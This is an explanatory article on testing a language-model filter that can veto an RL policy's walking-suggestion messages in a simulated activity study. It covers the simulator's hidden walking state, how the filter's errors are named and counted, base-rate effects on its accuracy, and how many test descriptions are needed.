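# Checking a language model's safety decisions against a simulator's hidden state when user descriptions are ambiguous

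## The system being tested: a language model that can block a learned policy's actions

An exercise app is about to send a user a message suggesting a walk. A program chose the message from a few figures, such as how much the user has walked lately. That morning the app asked how the user felt, and the user typed "I twisted my ankle". A language model reads this reply before the app sends the message, and it can block the message.

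Karine and Marlin (2025) built this arrangement and tested it on simulated people in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*. A learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that is fitted to data or rewards rather than written by hand, picks the message. The language model is a filter that can block the policy's choice, and AI safety researchers often call such a filter a guardrail. It relies mainly on the person's free-text description of how they are. If the person reports a twisted ankle, the right decision is fairly obvious. "I am tired" is harder because people who can walk and people who can't might both write it. A useful test also has to show how well the filter handles descriptions like this.

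### A policy with little to go on

Most policies of this kind come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to favour the actions that have brought higher rewards. In activity messaging, the reward is usually calculated from the person's step count. One example is HeartSteps, a walking-suggestion app that researchers have run in a series of trials since 2015. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents the policy designed for the app's second version, which decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. The policy's variables include the person's location, the temperature, steps in the past half hour, steps yesterday, how active the person has been around that time of day over the past week, and a measure of how many suggestions they have had recently. These variables would reflect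 a sprained ankle, if at all, only as a drop in steps.

The designers keep the list of variables short because each one adds quantities that the policy must estimate, and trials produce little data for estimating them. Karine and Marlin describe typical studies as having fewer than ten decisions a day, participants in the tens to low hundreds, and a length of several weeks to a year. The second, third and fourth HeartSteps trials had 59, 60 and 79 participants, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026). *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial, ADAPT, scheduled to begin in autumn 2026 with 75 participants over 36 weeks and two decisions a day from Monday to Saturday. That is at most 432 decisions per person, and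 each person gets their own policy. The outcome the policy tries to improve, how people feel about being active, is measured by a survey only once a week. Liu and colleagues therefore condense the sensor, app and survey data into a few summary variables for the policy.

Google's PEARL trial is a large exception. It enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users, and its policy used many more variables, including answers to a 20-question survey. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports that after one month, people who got the learned policy's messages walked about 296 more steps a day than people who got none. But users' written comments suggested that some messages rested on wrong assumptions about their surroundings, such as whether they had sidewalks or stairs nearby. More participants make it possible to estimate more variables, but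 a policy can't use a fact that none of its variables record, however many people enroll.

Karine and Marlin's policy chooses its actions by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that works well with little data. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions. A program has tried the first action 1,000 times with 600 successes, the second 1,000 times with 400, and the third only five times with two. If it always chose the action with the best record so far, it would probably choose the first forever and never find out whether the third is better. With Thompson sampling, the program instead draws a plausible success rate for each action based on its record, and takes the action with the highest draw. It chooses the first action about 82% of the time, the third about 18%, and the second almost never. These shares equal the probability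 that each action is the best one, given the record. After each try, the program updates the record, and the range of plausible rates for that action narrows.

The messaging app has four actions: no message, a general message, and two messages that each suit a different situation, such as being at home or being out. The plausible value of each action also depends on the day's variables. Two features of the method matter for the filter. First, its proposals are partly guesses, especially early on, because Karine and Marlin start the policy with no preference among the four actions and it has at most 50 daily decisions to learn from. Second, standard Thompson sampling chooses actions based only on the immediate reward, so it doesn't account for the later effect of wearing someone out with messages. Liao and colleagues added a correction for this in HeartSteps, but Karine and Marlin used the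 standard method.

### The filter loop

A language model that already understands ordinary sentences needs no trial data to work out what "I twisted my ankle" means for a walk. This is the main attraction of the design: the system gains a source of information about the person, and the policy has no new quantities to estimate. Karine and Marlin call the method LLM4TS. An earlier version, in Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Using LLMs to improve RL policies in personalized health adaptive interventions*, went by the name LLM+TS and has the same loop:

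1. The policy takes in its variables and proposes one of the four actions. If the proposal is "no message", the matter ends there and the app never calls the language model.
2. If the proposal is a message, the app assembles a prompt around the person's most recent description. The prompt also explains what the app does and how messages are thought to affect people, and it puts some preliminary questions to the model. The fullest version adds the last four rounds of variables, actions and rewards.
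3. The model answers the questions and then gives a verdict. If the verdict is against sending, the action becomes "no message". Otherwise the proposed message goes ahead unchanged.
4. The app carries out the resulting action and records the person's steps.
5. The policy updates its estimates from the variables, the action that the app really took, and the reward. The app then asks for a new description.

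In the twisted-ankle case, the model in the earlier version first answers preliminary questions. It gives a reason to send the message and a reason not to, and says whether there is any risk to the user, whether the user will disengage from the study, and whether there is a long-term consequence. The prompt also includes an explicit instruction not to message a user who is sick, injured or unable to walk. The model therefore doesn't have to work out from scratch what a considerate exercise app would do, and its main difficulty is telling from a sentence or two whether the instruction applies.

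Because of the fifth step, the policy's record after a block shows only a day with no message. It doesn't include the proposed message or the filter's reason for stopping it. The policy also never receives the user's description, so if the ankle is still bad the next day, it may well propose another walk, and the filter will have to block it again.

The filter can only veto. It can't replace the walking message with one about stretching, and it can't send anything on a day when the policy proposes silence, whatever the user's description says. Karine and Marlin wanted the researchers who run a study to keep full control over what participants read, and a veto preserves that control. Other systems give the language model more to do. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, a block comes with written feedback and the agent proposes a revised action. *Tailored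 Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) has a learned policy pick the type of message and a language model write the words. Those designs are harder to score than a veto, which is either right or wrong, because an evaluator also has to judge the quality of the revision or the wording.

Messaging policies had vetoes before language models existed. HeartSteps used a fixed rule that withheld suggestions whenever the phone's sensors indicated that the person might be driving. The rule covered only that condition and needed a sensor to detect it. A filter that reads free text can cover conditions nobody listed in advance, but its decisions are much harder to predict.

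### Why a simulator can mark each decision right or wrong

With real users, the filter's decisions are hard to check. If it blocks a message and the person walks very little that day, they may have been hurt and the block was right, or they may have been fine and the message would have got them out of the house. Nobody sees what would have happened if the message had gone out. If the filter allows the message and the person stays in, the reason could be a hurt ankle or a long meeting. A second reader could review the descriptions and grade the filter's decisions, but where a description is ambiguous, this reader has the same unclear sentence and can only add another guess.

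Counting a filter's decisions doesn't show how many were wrong. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents in live use that logs how often it allows and blocks, and treats those rates as a way to find cases worth investigating. Calculating error rates would require examples whose right answer is already known, or independent judgements of a sample. In a real trial, researchers should probably ask participants afterwards whether they had been able to walk. But the questions add to the burden on participants, and Karine and Marlin point out that people may be least likely to reply when something serious has happened to them, which is when the answer matters most.

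Each day, before the filter acts, Karine and Marlin's simulator determines whether the simulated person can walk. It draws the person's descriptions from a list written to match. Whether the person can walk is the hidden state, which neither the policy nor the filter receives. The hidden state determines the ground truth, meaning the right decision according to the simulator. If the person can walk, the message should go out, and otherwise it shouldn't.

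That rule lets an evaluator identify individual mistakes. In one case from the earlier version, the description read "I am dealing with anxiety". The model decided to send a message, and its stated reason was that a tailored message could be helpful. The decision was wrong because the simulated person could not walk that day, but it would have looked sensible in the log of a real trial.

The certainty comes from the rule, which is crude because it considers only whether the person can walk. If the policy proposes a message meant for someone at home while the person is out, allowing it counts as correct as long as the person can walk. This is reasonable for testing the filter, whose job is to catch what the policy's variables leave out, but a "correct" decision may not be good for the person.

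Each time the policy proposes a message, the outcome falls into one of four cells.

| | The person can walk, so the message is fine | The person cannot walk, so the app should withhold the message |
|---|---|---|
| The filter allows the message | Right allow | Wrong allow |
| The filter blocks the message | Wrong block | Right block |

The table excludes days on which the policy proposes no message, because the filter makes no decision on those days. Proposing no message may be an error, but it is the policy's error rather than the filter's. The number of decisions in the table therefore depends on how often the policy proposes a message, and two policies with the same filter and the same simulated person can produce quite different tables.

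### Names for the errors

The two kinds of error are usually called false positives and false negatives, but these names are ambiguous here because research fields disagree about what counts as positive. Karine and Marlin treat "send" as positive, so a false positive is a message that went out when it shouldn't have, and a false negative is a harmless message that the filter stopped.

Most papers on guardrails do the reverse. They treat the filter as a detector of harm, so the positive answer is "block". In *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, a false negative is unsafe content that gets through, and a false positive is safe content that the guardrail refuses. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 6.4% for a guardrail that blocked 64 harmless clinical questions. In *Parallax* (2026), which covers AI agents that take actions on a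 computer, the filter's strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, a false positive rate of 36%. Karine and Marlin would count all of these blocked questions and actions as false negatives.

The meaning of recall also depends on which answer counts as positive. For Karine and Marlin, it is the share of acceptable messages that the filter lets through, while in a guardrail paper it is the share of harmful items that the filter catches. A filter that blocks everything scores zero on the first measure and 100% on the second. Comparing recall figures from the two literatures without checking which definition each uses can therefore lead someone to recommend the worst filter.

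Naming errors after what the filter did is safer because the names keep their meaning whichever answer a source counts as positive. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical work on safety checks for AI agents, does something similar with the terms "false-block" and "miss". From here on, a wrong allow is an action that the filter lets through but the app should withhold according to the ground truth, and a wrong block is an action that the filter withholds but was fine according to the ground truth.

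"Intervention" is just as ambiguous. In health research it means contacting or treating the person, and *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists a walking suggestion as an intervention option. In robotics it often means stopping the learned policy. When the monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) raises an alarm, the intervention sets the robot's motion command to zero and locks its joints. *RESCUE* (2026) uses the word for measures such as halting a robot and resetting it. If a roboticist wrote that a filter "intervened" to mean that it stopped a message, a health researcher could think that a message was sent. Using "message" and "block" instead avoids this confusion.

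## Building the simulator, its hidden state and its user descriptions

The simulated users come from StepCountJITAI, a small program that simulates one person in an activity study of up to 50 days, with one decision a day. "JITAI" stands for "just-in-time adaptive intervention", health researchers' term for support that changes with a person's situation. Karine, Klasnja and colleagues built the first version for *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability* (2023), to test how well learned policies perform when that situation is inferred wrongly from sensor data. Karine and Marlin published the code with *StepCountJITAI* (2024) and added optional random variation between people and between days. Neither version contained any text. Karine and Marlin added the descriptions and the hidden walking state in three papers dated January, May and July 2025. The details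 changed between these papers, so the kinds of error a test can detect depend on the version it uses.

### A day in the simulation

The simulator numbers the app's four actions: no message (0), a general message (1) and two tailored messages (2 and 3). Each day it sets the context, a yes-or-no fact such as whether the user is stressed, by a fair coin toss. Each tailored message suits one value of the context. It matches on days when the context has that value and mismatches otherwise, but the general message can't mismatch.

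Habituation and disengagement risk are both numbers from 0 to 1. Habituation measures how much the person has stopped responding because they have received so many messages. Disengagement risk measures how close the person is to quitting. Karine and colleagues included disengagement risk because people in real studies sometimes abandon an app, for instance when they find it useless.

In the July version, Karine and Marlin update habituation $h$ and disengagement risk $d$ as follows:

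$$h_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0.9\,h_t & \text{no message} \\ \min(1,\; h_t + 0.05) & \text{any message} \end{cases}$$

$$d_{t+1} = \begin{cases} d_t & \text{no message} \\ 0.9\,d_t & \text{general or matching message, can walk} \\ \min(1,\; d_t + \eta) & \text{general or matching message, cannot walk} \\ \min(1,\; d_t + \epsilon) & \text{mismatched message, can walk} \\ \min(1,\; d_t + \epsilon + \eta) & \text{mismatched message, cannot walk} \end{cases}$$

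The extra steps above the person's baseline are then:

$$\text{extra steps} = \begin{cases} 50\,(1 - h_{t+1}) & \text{general message, can walk} \\ 200\,(1 - h_{t+1}) & \text{matching message, can walk} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A person who can't walk takes no steps, whatever the app sends. The 2023 and 2024 versions use the same equations but model a person who can always walk.

For someone with no habituation, a matching message raises habituation to 0.05 and adds 190 steps, while a general one adds 47.5. After twenty messages on consecutive days, habituation reaches 1 and further messages add no steps. A silent day lowers habituation by a tenth of its current level, so at 0.5 one silent day cancels the increase from one message. Silence doesn't change disengagement risk, which only a suitable message on a walking day can lower. A filter that blocks every message therefore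 stops the risk from rising but can't lower it.

In the 2023 and 2024 versions, a mismatched message adds 0.4 to the risk. In July Karine and Marlin cut this penalty, $\epsilon$, to 0.05 and tried values of 0.05 and 0.4 for $\eta$, the penalty for messaging someone who can't walk. The trial ends when the risk reaches 1 (the 2024 code sets the limit at 0.99). Starting from zero, three wrong allows in a row end the trial when $\eta$ is 0.4. When $\eta$ is 0.05, it takes twenty if the messages match the context. None of the papers reports fitting these numbers to data from a real trial, so they are assumptions about how quickly people lose patience.

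Every July trial starts with a person who can walk, but the papers don't give starting levels for habituation or disengagement risk. Anyone repeating the test should take these values from the code and report them. If the risk started at 0.3 rather than zero, for example, a trial at the harsh setting would end after two wrong "allow" decisions instead of three.

The July policy also has more information than a real one would. It receives the true context, habituation level and disengagement risk, although Karine and colleagues point out that no sensor measures the last two and that they are hard to obtain even by asking. The advantage is that only the walking state remains hidden.

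### How often the person can't walk

The simulator generates each day's walking state with a two-state Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of each state depends only on the previous day's state. Someone who can walk today can still walk tomorrow with probability $p_{11}$, and someone who can't walk today still can't tomorrow with probability $p_{00}$. These two probabilities set the test's base rate, which is how often the hidden state makes a message wrong.

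In the long run, people must leave the cannot-walk state as often as they enter it. If $s$ is the share of cannot-walk days, then $s\,(1 - p_{00}) = (1 - s)(1 - p_{11})$, and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{1 - p_{11}}{(1 - p_{11}) + (1 - p_{00})}$$

Karine and Marlin published results for four settings. The table gives the formula's result for each, along with the expected figures for a full 50-day trial that starts with a person who can walk.

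| $p_{11}$ | $p_{00}$ | Long-run share of cannot-walk days | Cannot-walk days in 50 | Average length of a spell | New spells in 50 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 25% | 12.3 | 1.1 days | 11.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 18.3 | 2 days | 9.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 9.1% | 4.4 | 2 days | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 5.3% | 2.6 | 1.1 days | 2.3 |

The values in the last column limit how much a trial can show about the filter. A simulated person writes a new cannot-walk description only at the start of a spell, so a trial in the rarest setting contains about two of them. Karine and Marlin ran five trials per setting, so that setting produced about a dozen cannot-walk descriptions. The filter receives even fewer because the policy sometimes proposes no message. An evaluator looking for rare misreadings should run the filter directly on the whole list of descriptions and use the trials to measure consequences.

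The spells are short, and their length doesn't depend on their cause, because the simulator picks the cause at random and the chain separately determines when the person recovers. A twisted ankle therefore lasts as long on average as a cold. With $p_{00} = 0.1$, nine out of ten people with a twisted ankle can walk the next day. This doesn't affect whether a single decision counts as right or wrong. But a filter that uses past descriptions would do worse here than it should if it relied on the sensible assumption that an ankle injured yesterday is still bad today.

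### Three ways of producing the descriptions

The three 2025 versions all use descriptions that ChatGPT wrote in advance. They differ in which states produce text and in how a day when the person cannot walk affects them.

| | January | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot-walk descriptions | 20 listed | 50 | 500 |
| Can-walk descriptions | None | 50 | 500 |
| When new text appears | When the person becomes unable to walk | At every change of state, and on 30% of the days when the person stays able to walk | As in May |
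| Added disengagement risk | 10% of the current level | A fixed amount | A fixed amount, 0.05 or 0.4 |
| Can the trial end early? | No | Yes | Yes |

The January version, which Karine and Marlin (2025) describe in *Combining LLM decision and RL action selection to improve RL policy*, produces a description only when the person can't walk. The app doesn't call the filter without a description, so the filter makes decisions only on days when it should block. It can wrongly allow but never wrongly block, and a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Disengagement also carries no penalty in this version, because Karine and Marlin set the limit for quitting above 1, and the disengagement risk can't get that high.

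The May version fixed the main problem by adding descriptions for people who can walk, so both kinds of error are now possible. Karine and Marlin asked ChatGPT for reasons why a user can't walk, and separately for examples of how a healthy participant feels today. Whenever the state changes, the simulator takes a new description from the matching list. Karine and Marlin also made the risk rise by a fixed amount when the app messages someone who can't walk, reasoning that people lose trust in an app that keeps suggesting walks after they have explained why they can't walk.

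July kept the same scheme with ten times as many texts, and specified that the latest description stays active until a new one replaces it. The 30% chance of a new description on an ordinary walking day is meant to mimic realistic response rates. However, people in the simulator always write a new text on the day their state changes, so once someone has written anything, their latest description comes from their current state.

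### What the human check shows

This kind of test depends on each description fitting its hidden state. Karine and Marlin checked the July lists by drawing 50 descriptions at random from each, hiding which list each came from, and sorting them by hand. Their sorting matched the intended state for all 100.

If 3% of all the texts were wrongly labelled, a random sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$). Finding no errors in 100 therefore rules out error rates above roughly 3% with 95% confidence. Only 50 of the sampled texts came from each list, so the limit for either list alone is nearly 6%, or somewhat under 30 of its 500 texts. The labels are accurate enough to compare filters that differ by ten percentage points, but not to tell whether a filter is right 99% or 99.9% of the time, because label errors could account for the whole difference.

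A second reason for caution is that the people sorting the texts had to distinguish reasons for not walking from reports of feeling fine, which is easier than judging whether the writer can walk. For example, a reader can correctly sort "I don't have time" as a reason without believing that the person is unable to walk.

The perfect score also shows that the lists contain little ambiguity, since readers who see only the text can name the state 100 times out of 100.

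### What "cannot walk" means in these lists

The July paper prints twenty examples from each list. Most of the cannot-walk examples are physical complaints, such as a pulled muscle, a sore knee or nausea. But six of the twenty give other reasons: unwillingness to walk, missing shoes, lack of time, having to wait for another person, and weather that is too hot or too cold. January's list has seven examples of this kind, including a family obligation and having nobody to walk with.

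Inside the simulator these labels are correct by definition. A person who can't find their shoes takes no steps all day, and a message raises their disengagement risk as much as it would for someone with a twisted ankle. In ordinary life, someone who has no time at eight in the morning might welcome a suggestion for the evening. The labels therefore cover more cases than the filter's instruction, at least in May, when the prompt prohibited messages to users who were sick, injured or unable to walk. If the model applies that instruction literally to "I don't have time" and sends the message, its decision counts as a wrong allow even though it followed the prompt.

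The simplest fix is to split the cannot-walk list into people who physically cannot walk and people who are busy, unwilling or put off by the weather, and to report errors separately for each group. The evaluator then has to decide whether a busy person should get a message, and write that decision into both the scoring rule and the prompt. Otherwise the error count combines misread descriptions with disagreements about who should get a message.

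The can-walk list has the opposite problem. All twenty printed examples are cheerful or at least content, such as "I feel energized", "I'm in high spirits" and "I feel productive", because the prompt specified people who feel fine. None describes someone who slept badly, or who is stiff from yesterday's run but plans to go out anyway. With lists like these, a crude rule that blocks whenever the person complains about anything would get nearly every case right. An evaluator can easily check for this by scoring such a rule alongside the language model. If the two score the same, the test is measuring whether the model can recognise a good mood.

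The filters still made mistakes, which Karine and Marlin traced to descriptions that don't clearly indicate whether the person can walk, such as the one about anxiety. They report that such descriptions came up on fewer than 6% of all days in the trial. The January version gives the same figure, and in that version text exists only on cannot-walk days. In a setting where those make up 25% of all days, 6% of the total would be almost a quarter of the days on which the filter could go wrong.

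Such texts are ambiguous to a reader but not within the simulator, because "I am dealing with anxiety" appears only in the cannot-walk list. Someone who had memorised the lists would never misjudge such a text. The simulator therefore counts the whole error against the filter, although a careful human given only the sentence could easily have made the same choice.

### Adding ambiguity on purpose

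The original simulator can vary how uncertain the context is, but not how ambiguous the text is. The policy in Karine and colleagues can't see whether the person is stressed, and instead gets a simulated sensor reading drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 for one context and on 1 for the other. The two curves overlap, and the parameter $\sigma$ sets their width. The best guess is the context whose centre is nearer to the reading, which is wrong about 10% of the time at $\sigma = 0.4$ and about 40% at $\sigma = 2$. Karine and Marlin provide a table of the $\sigma$ that gives a chosen error rate. At an error rate of 17%, policies that received the probability of each context gained 500 to 750 more steps per trial than policies that received only the best guess, partly because they learned to send nothing when the reading was unclear.

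The evaluator also needs to be able to adjust the descriptions. To be ambiguous within the simulator, a text has to appear in both lists, at frequencies that the evaluator sets and records. Suppose that "I am tired" makes up 12% of what people write when they can't walk and 4% of what they write when they can. Over 1,000 days in the 25% setting, it will be the active description on 30 of the 250 cannot-walk days and 30 of the 750 walking days, so a reader who sees it should put the chance that the person can't walk at 50%. In the 5.3% setting, the same frequencies give about 6 cannot-walk days and 38 walking days, so the lower base rate reduces that chance to 14%.

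An evaluator who wants to control ambiguity with a single number can have both states draw a fixed share of their descriptions from one common list, with identical frequencies. On days when the description comes from that list, the text carries no information about walking, and a reader's best guess is the more common state. In the 25% setting, a common share of 40% makes even the best possible reader wrong on 10% of days. Because the evaluator knows this unavoidable error rate in advance, they can tell whether a filter is doing badly or the text is unclear.

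Real people often report good and bad things together, as in "My knee is a bit sore but I've already been to the shops". These mixed messages belong in the common list, or in both lists at set frequencies. Asking a language model to write an ambiguous message from someone who can't walk is probably a mistake, because a writer who knows the person's state tends to reveal it. It is safer to have the model write the message without being told a state, and then have the simulator pair it with one. Human readers can then try to guess the state from each message. If they always guess correctly, the messages aren't ambiguous and the list has failed.

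To simulate outdated messages, the evaluator only has to drop the rule that every change of state produces a new text. Suppose instead that people reply on 30% of days whatever their state, and that the last reply stays active. The chance that the latest reply is exactly $k$ days old is then $0.3 \times 0.7^k$, and combining this with the walking chain gives the share of days with a misleading text. In the 25% setting, the filter would be reading an old "feeling fine" on about 55% of the days when the person can't walk. In the 37.5% setting, where spells last longer, the figure is about 41%. These effects are far larger than a few unclear sentences could produce. The May prompt presents the description as this morning's reply, so it would need to give the message's date for the filter to allow for its age.

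People may also not reply at all, and if they do so more often when something is wrong, silence is weak evidence of a problem. Suppose people reply on 60% of the days they can walk but only 30% of the days they can't. In the 25% setting, a missing reply then raises the chance that the person can't walk from 25% to 37%. The January and May versions can't use this evidence, because without a description the app skips the filter and sends whatever the policy proposed. An evaluator should either call the filter on those days, with a note that no reply came, or count those messages separately as unchecked.

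Once the descriptions are ambiguous, the evaluator has to check whether the filter could infer the hidden state from anything else in the prompt. The fullest July prompt includes the last four days of actions and rewards. If the app sent a matching message yesterday and the person took no extra steps, they were unable to walk yesterday, unless habituation had already reached its maximum. With $p_{00} = 0.5$, knowing this raises the chance that they can't walk today from 37.5% to 50%. With $p_{00} = 0.1$, it lowers the chance from 25% to 10%, because almost everyone in that setting recovers overnight. A filter that used this information would make fewer errors than the supposed minimum, so the calculation of unavoidable error has to cover everything in the prompt.

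All these frequencies are still invented, and checking how closely they resemble what real participants write would require real data. But they are explicit, so an evaluator can vary them to see whether a filter's ranking depends on them.

### Other sources of a right answer

The simulator's ground truth comes from a rule about the hidden state. It could also come from branching, which means restoring the simulator to the same moment, running both choices and comparing the results.

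One option is a hindsight rule, which labels past decisions using what the records show later. With records from a real study, an evaluator might count any day with fewer than 500 steps as a day when the person couldn't walk. The descriptions are then real, with their ambiguities and gaps, but the labels are much less reliable. Suppose that people can't walk on 5.3% of days and that the rule flags all of these, but also flags 5% of ordinary days because someone left the watch on its charger or sat in meetings. Out of 1,000 days, the rule would flag 53 correctly and about 47 wrongly, so nearly half of its cannot-walk labels would be wrong.

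Worse, the label depends on the decision it is used to judge. A message can raise someone's step count from 400 to 600, and the rule then labels them as able to walk. If the filter had blocked the message, the same person would have stayed at 400 and the block would have looked correct. A hindsight rule therefore makes a filter that blocks a lot look more accurate than it is. Records that the message doesn't affect, such as a doctor's note or the person's answer the next day about whether they had been able to walk, avoid this problem where they exist.

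The other alternative is a panel of experts, which Haag, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used in *The Last JITAI?* to judge exercise messages for people recovering from heart disease. They invented three patients and put each in five situations. For each of these fifteen cases, ten health professionals, ten laypeople and GPT-4, in ten separate chats, decided whether to send a message and, if so, wrote it, making 450 decisions in all. Another 27 laypeople and 11 professionals then rated the decisions, without being told the source of any but the last few.

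Haag and colleagues intended the professionals' answers as the "gold standard", but raters gave them an average of 4.59 on a seven-point scale of appropriateness, about the same as the laypeople's 4.58 and well below GPT-4's 5.46. The model dates from June 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current systems. The problem with the standard remains, though. An evaluator who had counted every departure from the professionals' answers as an error would have penalised the model for decisions that other professionals preferred.

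This may be partly because the raters judged the decision and the wording together, and a friendly, well-written message can make up for poor timing. Haag and colleagues note that writing such messages isn't a normal part of these professionals' work. The raters also disagreed among themselves. Agreement between lay raters averaged 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The professional raters have no such figure because most answers had only one professional rating.

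One of the fictional patients had a cold. GPT-4 suggested a light walk, and a professional objected that they "would rather rest to recover from the cold." Another professional raised a similar objection to a message that a fellow professional had written for the same patient in the same situation. The case description stated the patient's condition, so they disagreed only about whether someone with a cold should get a message at all. The July simulator settles this by stipulation, because "I have a cold" is on its cannot-walk list.

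A panel is better suited to that kind of question than to grading individual decisions. Before the test, its members can say which conditions should stop a message. Cases on which they disagree can go into a separate category, where neither decision counts as an error. Members can also estimate how many of 100 people who write "I am tired" could manage a walk. The simulator can use that estimate as a starting frequency until real records provide a better one.

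## Scoring the filter's decisions

Before letting a language model filter a policy's messages, Karine and Marlin tested how well it could read the descriptions. They took descriptions from both lists, asked the model whether the app should send a message for each one, and compared its answers with the hidden state. They used 100 descriptions in May 2025, half from each list, and repeated the test in July with the longer lists. The table shows the share of correct answers.

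| Model | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 87% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 99.9% |

The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All three models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models would perform. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with models from 2026, although the method and the simulator are available in *LLM4TS*, a small Python package on PyPI. A rerun would need harder descriptions, because Llama 3 70B made only one error on the July lists and a better model could hardly improve on that.

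The July figures are also for only one version of the prompt, which included the preliminary questions but not the last four days of actions and rewards. Most of the July trials used the longer prompt with that history, and Karine and Marlin give no error counts for that prompt.

### Which errors the accuracies contain

An accuracy of 88.1% could come from a filter that sends walking suggestions to injured people or from one that withholds them from healthy people. Besides recall, which for them is the share of fine messages that the filter allows, Karine and Marlin report precision, the share of allowed messages that were fine to send, and F1, which combines the two:

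$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. This is a kind of average (the harmonic mean), so it always lies between precision and recall. For Llama 3 8B, however, the published precision is 0.992, the recall 0.881 and the F1 0.866. An F1 below both of the others is impossible if all three describe the same thing.

The actual recall can be worked out from the other scores. Karine and Marlin don't make this calculation, and it assumes that the test used all 500 descriptions for each state. Solving the formula for recall gives

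$$R = \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1} = \frac{0.866 \times 0.992}{1.984 - 0.866} \approx 0.768$$

Llama 3 8B therefore allowed about 384 of the 500 fine messages and wrongly blocked about 116. An accuracy of 88.1% on 1,000 descriptions means 119 errors, so it also wrongly allowed about 3 messages. The same steps give the table's remaining figures for the other two models.

| Model | Wrong allows, out of 500 | Wrong blocks, out of 500 | Share of fine messages blocked |
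|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 80 | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 116 | 23.2% |

Karine and Marlin's paper also contains confusion matrices, which count every combination of true state and verdict. Those counts match the rebuilt ones exactly. Rebuilding the counts is still useful because many papers publish only the summary scores.

The counts also explain the odd recall of 0.881. Llama 3 8B was right on 76.8% of the can-walk descriptions and 99.4% of the cannot-walk descriptions, which average to 88.1%. The published "recall" must be this average over both classes, while the precision and F1 are for "send" alone. When the two lists are equally long, the average always equals the accuracy, so the recall and accuracy columns are identical for all three models. Someone who read 0.881 as the recall for "send" would conclude that the filter blocks about 12% of fine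 messages, when it blocks 23%.

Of the three models' 202 errors, 196 were wrong blocks. By contrast, the only error that Karine and Marlin quote in the May paper is a wrong allow, the message to the person dealing with anxiety, and they don't divide that paper's errors by type. Llama 3 8B's 87% accuracy there means 13 errors on 100 descriptions. If all 13 were wrong allows, the model missed 26% of the people who couldn't walk, and if all were wrong blocks, it missed nobody. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an evaluation should always publish the four counts.

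### The same filter at different base rates

The July test used equal numbers of descriptions from people who could and couldn't walk. In the simulated trials, people can't walk on 5.3% to 37.5% of days, depending on the setting. The filter's two error rates should stay about the same across settings, because the descriptions come from the same lists, but the chance that a given block is correct changes a lot.

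Take 1,000 days in the setting where people can't walk on 25% of them, and suppose the policy proposes a message every day. Llama 3 8B correctly blocks 99.4% of the messages on the 250 cannot-walk days, or about 249. It also blocks 23.2% of the messages on the 750 days when the person can walk, which adds 174 wrong blocks. About 59% of its blocks are right. In the 5.3% setting, it makes about 52 right blocks and 220 wrong ones, so only 19% are right. In general, if $s$ is the share of cannot-walk days, the share of blocks that are right is

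$$\frac{0.994\,s}{0.994\,s + 0.232\,(1 - s)}$$

The next table applies this to the July test and the four simulated settings. For comparison, the last column shows the accuracy of a filter that never blocks anything.

| Share of cannot-walk cases | Right blocks per 1,000 | Wrong blocks per 1,000 | Blocks that are right | Accuracy of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy of never blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
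| 50% (the July test) | 497 | 116 | 81% | 88% | 50% |
| 37.5% | 373 | 145 | 72% | 85% | 62.5% |
| 25% | 249 | 174 | 59% | 82% | 75% |
| 9.1% | 90 | 211 | 30% | 79% | 91% |
| 5.3% | 52 | 220 | 19% | 78% | 95% |

In the two settings where cannot-walk days are rarest, Llama 3 8B is less accurate than having no filter, even though it catches nearly everyone who can't walk and having no filter catches nobody. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so when cannot-walk days are rare, it mostly measures how often the filter avoids blocking people who can walk. An evaluator should therefore report separately the share of people who can't walk that the filter misses and the share of people who can walk that it blocks, then calculate the expected proportions of correct and mistaken blocks at the base rate where the filter will be used.

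The filter's "allow" verdicts are much more reliable than its blocks. Even in the 25% setting, only about 1.5 of roughly 578 allowed messages go to someone who can't walk. In a healthy population, though, a block would be weak evidence that anything was wrong.

These figures are averages over many days, but errors within a trial tend to come in runs. A description stays active until the person writes another, and a model on a low-randomness setting will usually give the same verdict on the same text. When people who can walk one day have a 0.95 probability of being able to walk the next, a can-walk description lasts three days on average. One misread "I feel focused" can therefore cause the person to lose three messages.

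### How many descriptions are enough

Llama 3 70B made no wrong blocks in 500 attempts, but its true rate of wrong blocks could still be above zero. As with the hand-checked labels, a sample with no errors only sets an upper limit on the error rate. A common rule of thumb is that if $n$ independent trials produce no errors, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Similar limits can be calculated when there are a few errors.

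| Errors observed | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | With 500 descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.6% |
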